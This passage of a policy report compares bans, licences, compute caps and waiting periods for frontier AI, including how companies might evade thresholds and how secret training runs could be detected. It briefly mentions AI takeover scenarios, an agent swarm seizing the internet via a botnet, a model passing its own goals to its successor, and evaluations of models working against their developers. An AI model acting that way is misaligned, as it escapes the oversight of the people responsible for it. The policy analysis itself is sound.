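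Before the pause could end, Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and the new staff would have to write rules. Officials took 441 days to write a virus research policy that was due in 120, even though the agencies responsible already existed. If the department took as long, the pause would last more than 14 months. Taken literally, the condition that the department be "fully staffed" might never be met, since government departments nearly always have vacancies.

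The exit condition also depends on who runs the government. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by quickly filling them and approving a few pages of lenient rules. Neither course would require anyone to show that the next generation of models was safer than the last. The sponsors see that as the job of the permanent system that follows the pause.

Under that system, Corrin would need to obtain a charter from the department, submit a plan before development, and get final approval before public deployment. Licensing would therefore replace the pause. Superintelligence would stay forbidden, and the department could not make an exception for Corrin, however good Corrin's evidence was. But a later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban by passing an ordinary law.

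The sponsors justify all this partly by quoting the companies. In their press release of 3 September, they note that Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology advanced faster than the safeguards. They say that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour such statements. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had disclosed its two-week training pause the month before, but largely right about the industry. Casar told reporters that in no other industry do companies decide on voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk.

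The bill has some support inside the companies. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill remains in committee.

### A treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has drafted an international agreement that mainly restricts compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds. The last column uses the standard formula from earlier, six operations per parameter per token.

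| Training compute | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | 1 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion tokens |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities | 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Corrin's smaller model, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |

The agreement combines a review trigger at 10^22 with a prohibition at 10^24. At the rental prices used earlier, a run at the upper limit would cost about $1.5 million, so the rule is far stricter than any in American law. Corrin's smaller model is 36 times over the limit.

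Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also note that some near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly above the cap. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24. The cap would apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models.

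The draft also caps post-training, at a lower level. Otherwise, a company could use reinforcement learning to keep making an existing powerful model more capable without starting a large new run.

Scher and colleagues prefer compute thresholds to capability thresholds mainly because countries that don't trust each other could verify compliance. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor. A treaty with a capability threshold would require the United States and China to agree on tests, run them on each other's most sensitive models, and trust that nobody had hidden an ability. They also couldn't test a model until somebody had built it, which would be too late if one misaligned superintelligence could end human control for good, as some people think.

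The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of its rated speed, could reach the monitored band (10^22 operations) without approval in about 18 days, but it would take about five years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10^24.

### Restrictions on research

A cap on training operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today would need 10^24 after about five years if algorithmic efficiency increased 2.5-fold each year, or after two years if it increased tenfold each year. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that would bring AI closer to superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

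The restrictions on algorithm research are the most intrusive part of the plan, because a better algorithm, unlike a chip, may begin as an idea on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted but expect that the list might grow. It's hard to see how a narrow list could work, because a method that makes it cheaper to train a dangerous model usually makes it cheaper to train a harmless one too. If Corrin found a way to train its medical models with a tenth of the data, the same method might help somebody build a superintelligence under the cap.

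Governments restrict some dangerous knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Few people outside weapons laboratories need that information, but thousands of companies and universities work on machine learning.

The research ban is still essential to the plan. If it failed, the cap would probably provide only a few years of delay, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

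### From a six-month pause to a freeze on data centres

The campaign for prohibitions began with a more modest proposal, the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 1,000 executives and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes it at length.

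The threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague, because OpenAI had not said how much compute it used for GPT-4 and "more powerful" could refer to compute, test scores or usefulness. A minimum period is easier to understand, but it isn't tied to how long the necessary safety work takes. The letter called on laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and nobody knew whether six months would be enough. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

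The 2025 statement went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did tens of thousands of others.

Both conditions have to hold. If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe but most people still didn't want it, the ban would stay. Requiring public support makes sense if superintelligence could take people's jobs or concentrate power even when it works as intended. It also partly addresses the consent problem, since the public would have to agree to the risk.

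The statement leaves open who would decide whether its conditions are met, and the decision could depend heavily on how the question is asked. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% presumably gave lower odds or no clear answer. Someone who wanted to lift the ban could count them as a majority for safety, even though most people wouldn't call a 9% chance of extinction safe. A workable test would have to specify which scientists count, what probability of disaster they may accept, and how many of them have to agree.

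Sanders introduced the data centre bill on 25 March 2026, six months before the ban on superintelligence. The earlier bill would instead stop construction and upgrades at AI data centres. Its definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

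Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring the government to review AI products before release and ensuring that the economic gains benefit workers. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. They would have to let affected communities reject projects and require the jobs to be union jobs. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

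This bill is a weak limit on dangerous models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls it a "reasonable pause" to AI development in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, but companies could go on training with the chips they already have. Corrin's run on 1 March would be legal if its 100,000 chips were already installed. The bill would mainly affect later generations of models, and only if companies couldn't build data centers in other countries. To discourage building abroad, it would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws.

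The moratorium's exit conditions also don't bind later Congresses, which could repeal it without meeting any of them. In practice, the conditions are what the sponsors want in return for ending the freeze. Several, such as union wages, have little to do with whether a model is safe. Including them could attract a broader coalition but makes the freeze less likely to end quickly.

### Why supporters distinguish an exit test from a licence

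A ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe requires somebody to decide whether it is safe. They would need much the same evidence as a safety reviewer: what the systems can do, how well people can control them, and what would happen if the controls failed. So the 2025 statement and the MIRI agreement both include a review, even though they forbid the activity in the meantime.

But the review would cover the whole technology. Under a licence, Corrin could submit a safety case for its own model and get permission while its competitors were still waiting. Under the ban, the same safety case might help persuade scientists that the field had solved the problem, but Corrin couldn't get an exemption. This removes much of the reward for being the first to persuade a regulator, but it also makes careful developers wait for careless ones.

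Scher and colleagues make a more basic argument for rejecting licensing, which is that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If so, even a licensing office with excellent staff and full access would have no reliable standard for judging applications. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but they treat superintelligence as an exception.

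Supporters of licences can fairly reply that a competent office in that position would refuse everybody, with the same result as a ban. But an office that can grant licences will face pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake every time one of them has a new model, and each application is another opportunity for a mistake. Lifting a treaty ban would take a public decision by several governments, which is harder to obtain by lobbying than a single agency's approval, but also harder to obtain when the evidence really has changed.

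The Sanders–Casar pause is much closer to a licensing requirement than either of these bans, because the only condition for lifting it is that a licensing department exists.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill often start with the benefits it would give up. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower prices. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. His reply is fairly convincing for the permanent ban, since a specialised medical model need not exceed people at most tasks, but less so for the pause, which applies at 10^25 operations whatever the model is for. Scher and colleagues openly accept that their agreement would give up useful capabilities, end the American lead and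 impose losses on industry.

Vague definitions are a more serious problem in a criminal law than in a licensing rule. A company that is unsure whether it needs a licence can ask, but a manager who guesses wrong about a ban could go to prison. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Supporters can argue that legislatures often use broad words and let an agency fill in the details. That would work if the department published a list of tests and passing marks before anyone could be prosecuted, but the ban is meant to apply to systems far beyond any existing test. The MIRI cap avoids the problem because Corrin can calculate its own training compute, but it also forbids many models that are nowhere near superintelligent.

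Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wants a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. MIRI's own estimate supports his objection to a unilateral ban. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban would apply even before any were reached. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

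An exit test can also be impossible to pass. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. If that's right, experiments on models below 10^24 FLOP, or on the models of 2025, can't fully show that a superintelligence would be safe, and the ban forbids building one to find out. Supporters have to hope that researchers will develop a theory good enough to predict how more capable systems behave, as engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before building it. Nobody can say how long that would take, which is one reason for expecting a halt to last decades.

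One way to address this is to lift the ban in steps. The MIRI agreement allows its members to change the thresholds, so the council could raise the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24, let researchers study the resulting models for a year, and then decide whether to raise it again. Raising the cap in steps would produce evidence that a fixed cap can't, and it would suit people who expect capabilities to grow gradually. It would not reassure those who expect dangerous abilities to appear suddenly, since any increase might prove fatal.

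A legislature could also give the ban an expiry date, say five years out, and require a vote to renew it. Supporters would then have to keep making their case, and the ban could not last indefinitely just because its exit test was impossible to meet. But legislatures often fail to act. If Congress deadlocked, a ban with no expiry date would stay in place even after the danger had passed, while a ban with an expiry date would lapse and make superintelligence legal whether or not anybody had learned to control it.

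## Waiting periods and limits on the pace of progress

A government could limit how fast AI improves, instead of approving projects one at a time or forbidding a class of models. For example, it could make Corrin wait a few months before using a new model to help build the next one. Supporters call this approach pacing.

Proponents of limiting the pace of progress mainly want to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, interpreted the letter as claiming that companies are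 close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it is a good response. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, he took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

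Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable account of how researchers would use the time. But they will presumably learn even more from the next generation of models, so the same argument could always justify building one more generation before pausing.

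His September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The heads of several rival companies supported it, but the US and Chinese governments, which matter most, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

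Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the idea into five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
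- Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.
- Regulators would block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period ends automatically unless a qualified agency extends it, and no one has to determine that the model is safe. Safety research is exempt, so Corrin could use its new model during the wait to look for flaws in the model itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away without shutting it down.

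The capability thresholds work more like a review trigger. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes them as checkpoints where a company needs evidence that its model has specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. An agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't propose any values. Under this rule, capabilities could grow only as fast as safety research allowed. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. His rule would still produce a pause if safety research got stuck.

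### What a 75-day wait does to development

Suppose Corrin finishes a model on 1 July and normally needs 120 days to develop the next one with its help. With a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, Corrin can't use the model to develop its successor until 14 September. If Corrin does no useful work on the successor before then, the cycle takes 120 + 75 = 195 days.

In practice, Corrin's staff would keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research twice as fast, 75 days with the old model achieve as much as 37.5 days with the new one. The wait then delays the work by only 37.5 days, and the cycle takes 157.5 days. The table shows how many cycles fit into two years (730 days). The last column assumes that better AI has cut the basic cycle to 60 days.

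| Rule | Cycles in two years, at 120 days each | Cycles in two years, at 60 days each |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| 75-day wait, half of it overlapping | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 75-day wait, adding fully to the cycle | 3.7 | 5.4 |

If a development cycle takes 120 days, the wait removes 24% of the cycles when half of it overlaps with development and 38% when none does. For a 60-day cycle, the figures are 38% and 56%. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while development is slow and a much larger one if AI research accelerates sharply. Even if Corrin could build a successor instantly, a wait with no overlap would limit it to fewer than ten generations in two years. This should make the rule easier to accept for people who doubt that progress will accelerate, because if they're right, it will slow development only slightly.

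The number of cycles is only a rough guide to progress, though. Corrin could respond by making each generation a bigger improvement, with longer training runs and more experiments between them. It would then have fewer new models to test, but each would differ more from the last and be harder to predict.

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled how waiting periods would affect capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland considers generous.

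### Anthropic's experiments on itself

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei says no incident prompted this. The company is also holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

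Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. It found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is at least candid, given that in February Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

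Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's research continues while the training run is on hold. The 14-day wait, though shorter, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid automation.

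### Capping research compute instead

Amodei prefers checkpoints to compute caps. Lifland and colleagues disagree, and want to cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. After the change, the share for this research falls to 19%, the share for customers rises to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, nearly triples to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

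That is several times the delay they expect from a 60- to 90-day wait, although both estimates come from the group proposing the cap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, however, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as only similar to or slightly better than waiting periods. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a wait has longer-term benefits.

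The same group has made some of the best arguments for Amodei's preference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the July letter, points out that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is least useful. A cap also treats careful and careless companies alike. If Corrin caught its model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor, a cap would only slow Corrin down, while a safety-based rule could require it to withdraw the model and fix the problem.

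However, a safety-based rule needs someone who can judge whether a model is safe, while an auditor can measure a company's compute use without making that judgment. As long as safety cases are as weak as Corrin's was, a cap or a fixed waiting period seems a more dependable way to slow progress.

### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft of the federal SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The limits could apply to the capabilities or to the inputs that produce them, such as research compute.

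The draft could stop fully automated AI research without mentioning it. Suppose the regulator rules that capabilities may grow at most twice as fast as they do today. Wiblin expects that progress might become 2, 5, 10 or even 20 times as fast once AIs do essentially all the work of building their successors. At a fivefold speed-up, Corrin would break the law, and would have to give the AIs doing its research much less compute or put people back into the process. A limit on inputs could prevent full automation more directly, for example by holding the compute that AIs may use for AI research below what full automation requires. Such a limit would amount to a ban if the regulator never raised it.

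A growth limit could also have no effect. If full automation only kept progress at its current rate, which the Institute for Progress considers possible, a company could automate everything and still comply with the law.

The timetable for the growth limits may matter more than their wording. If they are among the measures that would take 18 months to start, they could not apply before mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, but Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027. California's proposed cap on the compute that companies use for AI-run research might come sooner, since the legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor has promised to follow through.

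### A limit that rises every day

An older proposal would have controlled the pace of progress with two limits on the compute used in a training run, both rising slightly every day on a published schedule. Official inspectors would supervise runs above the lower limit and could halt them. Runs above the upper limit would be forbidden unless a large majority of an expert board found the safety case convincing and every participating country agreed.

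The daily increase was meant to avoid a sudden jump at the end of a pause. If the compute available for the largest runs grows fourfold a year, lifting a two-year freeze all at once allows a run 16 times as large as any before it. A limit that rises by 0.38% a day allows a run of the same size after two years, but regulators see many models of intermediate size before then.

Better algorithms would undermine a limit like this, so the board could also vote to lower it quickly. If someone found a way to train the same model with half the compute, the board could halve the limit, which would then take about six months to return to its previous level. The proposal also counted the compute used to train any model that had produced training data. This closes a gap in the EU's rules, since a company that trained on solutions from Corrin's model would have to count Corrin's training run as well as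 its own.

A limit that rises on fixed dates is hard to change by lobbying, but it rises even if safety research has made no progress. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*, OpenAI has described an alternative in which limits on intelligence would rise gradually as safety techniques improve. Someone would then have to judge whether the techniques had improved enough, a judgment that fixed dates avoid.

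### Whether the wait is long enough

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He pictures a car driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says that the driver needs to stop but Amodei proposes only to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the wait adds 84 days in total.

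Recent evaluations suggest that he is right about the 14 days. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability to a confirmed rating. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and Apollo's study of whether OpenAI's models could work against the company is due to take four months. So 75 days is roughly enough for one serious investigation, with almost no time left to fix what it finds. Amodei would presumably answer that the agency can extend the wait, but it would need a reason to do so before the first 75 days were over. AI Futures Project has suggested a lag of about nine months, which would leave time to investigate and to fix any problems found.

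A longer wait would not satisfy Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. He objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz supports the testing and risk assessments but doubts that they will constrain companies, since a company that wanted to game them probably could. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. That's a fair question, because fear of authoritarian rivals is no objection to a pause that binds them too. Amodei would have to base his case against such a pause on AI's benefits and on his confidence that companies can build it safely.

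### What counts as a much stronger model

Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase he doesn't define. Suppose the law defines it as a gain of ten points on a capability index. Corrin could improve its model by three points a month and never have to wait, though after a year the model would be 36 points better.

Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait, instead of with the version just before it. Corrin's fourth update, at 12 points, would then trigger the rule. AI Futures Project's version avoids the definition by allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An age limit is much easier to check than a capability gap, but it is cruder because it would delay trivial updates and breakthroughs equally.

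### Competitors that don't wait

A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This competitive pressure is a good reason to doubt that other companies will follow Anthropic's example, but it is also why Amodei wants a law that binds every American frontier company.

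An American law would not bind Chinese companies. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without falling behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six or seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 if Chinese companies couldn't copy American ones. Chinese companies train on American models' outputs and use methods that American companies have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has a more durable advantage in AI compute, with about nine times as much as China.

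A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would therefore probably fit within the lead, with little to spare. The waiting period is weak here because it restricts research but not sales. If Corrin released its new model on the first day of the wait, a foreign competitor could start learning from it 75 days before Corrin's own researchers could use it to build a successor. AI Futures Project considers early public access a benefit because society sees a model before developers use it to build the next one. A government that worried more about China could apply the wait to releases too.

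It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington, and none had a clear answer. Without one, officials can always say the country needs a larger lead before it slows down.

### Whether the leading companies gain

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out everyone else. Freedom Bunker reports that he also criticizes Amodei for writing at length about aligning AI without ever discussing how to align the officials who would control it.

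The waiting period does little to protect incumbents. Amodei would apply it only to frontier companies, and a company months behind gains from any delay to the leader. The discretionary parts of the plan deserve more suspicion, because a regulator that decides which models are safe enough could favour a company it likes or punish one it doesn't. A uniform wait or compute cap gives the regulator less opportunity to do this.

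Anthropic's record makes the suspicion understandable. Hashim thought the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October showed its business interests winning out over its safety concerns. That draft would have overridden state frontier safety laws, whereas Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. The November plan is much less favourable to Anthropic than the draft.

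### Preparing before slowing down

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to fix this with a conditional definition. IFP would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute from that research into safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress under this scheme might still be much faster than it is today.

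IFP is not sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, so it recommends first building the ability to slow down. It wants measures that have few drawbacks, or clear benefits, even if the danger proves small. Its 23 recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, transparency about automated research, and technology for checking how companies and countries use their chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that their kind of pacing will be impossible without this work. They also fear that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a broad ban on data centres.

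AI Futures Project disagrees about how much preparation is necessary. It thinks the US government could already order a temporary halt, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers, and work out something better during the halt. If the alarm were false, this would be far more expensive than IFP's plan.

Whether it is better to prepare first or to start with a waiting period now depends largely on how soon AI research could be fully automated. A simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while OpenAI has aimed for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. The evidence that progress is accelerating has also grown stronger since the summer. In August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities, but a later METR study that included Anthropic's unreleased models found that progress at Anthropic was about twice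 as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If full automation is five years away, preparing first is clearly the better plan. If it could come next summer, a government that has only prepared will have little time to use what it has built, so it would make more sense to start with a modest wait now and lengthen it as the evidence comes in.

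## How each kind of rule is evaded and enforced

Waiting periods, licences and bans all depend on companies obeying them or getting caught breaking them. Some companies will arrange their work so that a rule doesn't apply to them, which is often legal. Others may hide what they are doing.

### Staying just under the line

If a rule applies above 10^26 FLOP, Corrin can plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 and lose almost no capability. A bigger problem is that a developer can stay under the threshold and then add capability by a method the law doesn't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) looks for such methods under President Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047.

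One way to evade a compute threshold is heavy fine-tuning. Suppose Corrin trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then trains it further on general data with another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither step alone crosses 10^26. The EU would probably add the two together. Biden's order didn't specify whether to add them. SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already over the threshold, so it would not have covered Corrin's model.

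Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it adds up to more than 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because it is roughly the smallest increase with a detectable effect on general ability. A model's loss varies randomly by about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%. Under the scaling law they use, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4% more. Corrin's fine-tuning comes to 33%, so it would count.

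The exemption for smaller amounts of fine-tuning spares a lot of harmless work. When they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. But the 15% figure is about general ability, and they cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A company could therefore add a dangerous skill while staying well within the exemption. A law could address this by covering fine-tuning for certain purposes, such as hacking, regardless of how much compute it uses.

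### Dividing the work and reusing models

Companies can also spread the work over several models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that learning from an existing "teacher" model can cut the compute a new model needs by up to a factor of ten. Corrin could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and use it to build a product below the threshold. A regulator that checks only released models above the threshold would review neither. Two companies could do the same, with one training the teacher and the other buying its outputs.

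They propose two remedies. The law could treat a new model as over the threshold whenever its teacher was, whether or not the teacher was released. It could also set a threshold ten times lower for any model built this way, which would be 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Tracing the teacher is more precise, but a company that buys another developer's outputs may not know how much compute went into them. The lower threshold is easier to apply but much less precise. In one experiment they describe, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, which is much smaller than the tenfold cut in the threshold. If most developers reuse older models in some way, the lower threshold would also apply to nearly everyone.

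Another technique, model expansion, adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model. It saves 20% to 76% of the compute, so one proposal is to halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to be safe. Developers can also shift compute from training a model to running it. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. This is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but less of an obstacle for someone who wants only a few very good answers.

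These remedies suit a review trigger better than a ban, because a lower threshold catches more harmless models, which a review only delays. Discretion also works better with reviews, since a criminal ban leaves much less room for it. For example, the European Commission can decide that a model below 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so a developer gains less by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24.

### Moving abroad

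Whether a company can avoid a rule by training in another country depends on what the rule covers. The EU's duties apply to models on its market, so a company that wants European customers can't avoid them by training elsewhere. A ban on training inside a country's borders is much easier to avoid, unless it also covers companies headquartered there.

Corrin's founders could then leave and start a new company, but they would still need chips. Belfield suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Eventually, only countries with a certified regulatory system could import such chips. The concentration of the chip supply chain makes this more practical. Many steps have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

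A developer facing a permanent ban has a much stronger reason to rebuild a data centre on another continent than one that expects approval within a few months.

### How to find a secret training run

A secret training run needs chips, electricity and staff. The table uses assumptions from Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. They assume that Nvidia H100 chips run at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic used in the report's earlier estimates.

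| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in four months | Power for the chips alone | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, sometimes satellites |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 70 kilowatts | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, monitoring of the black market |
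| 10^23 FLOP | 10 | 7 kilowatts | Very little |

Detection therefore gets much harder as the permitted amount of compute falls. Scher and colleagues think governments that had prepared could find every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day of an agreement, those above 100 within 100 days, and those above 16 in about two years. Those estimates seem optimistic for a country that is trying to hide its chips. Detection also gets harder as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, then within a little over four years inspectors will need to look for clusters of 100 chips instead of 10,000.

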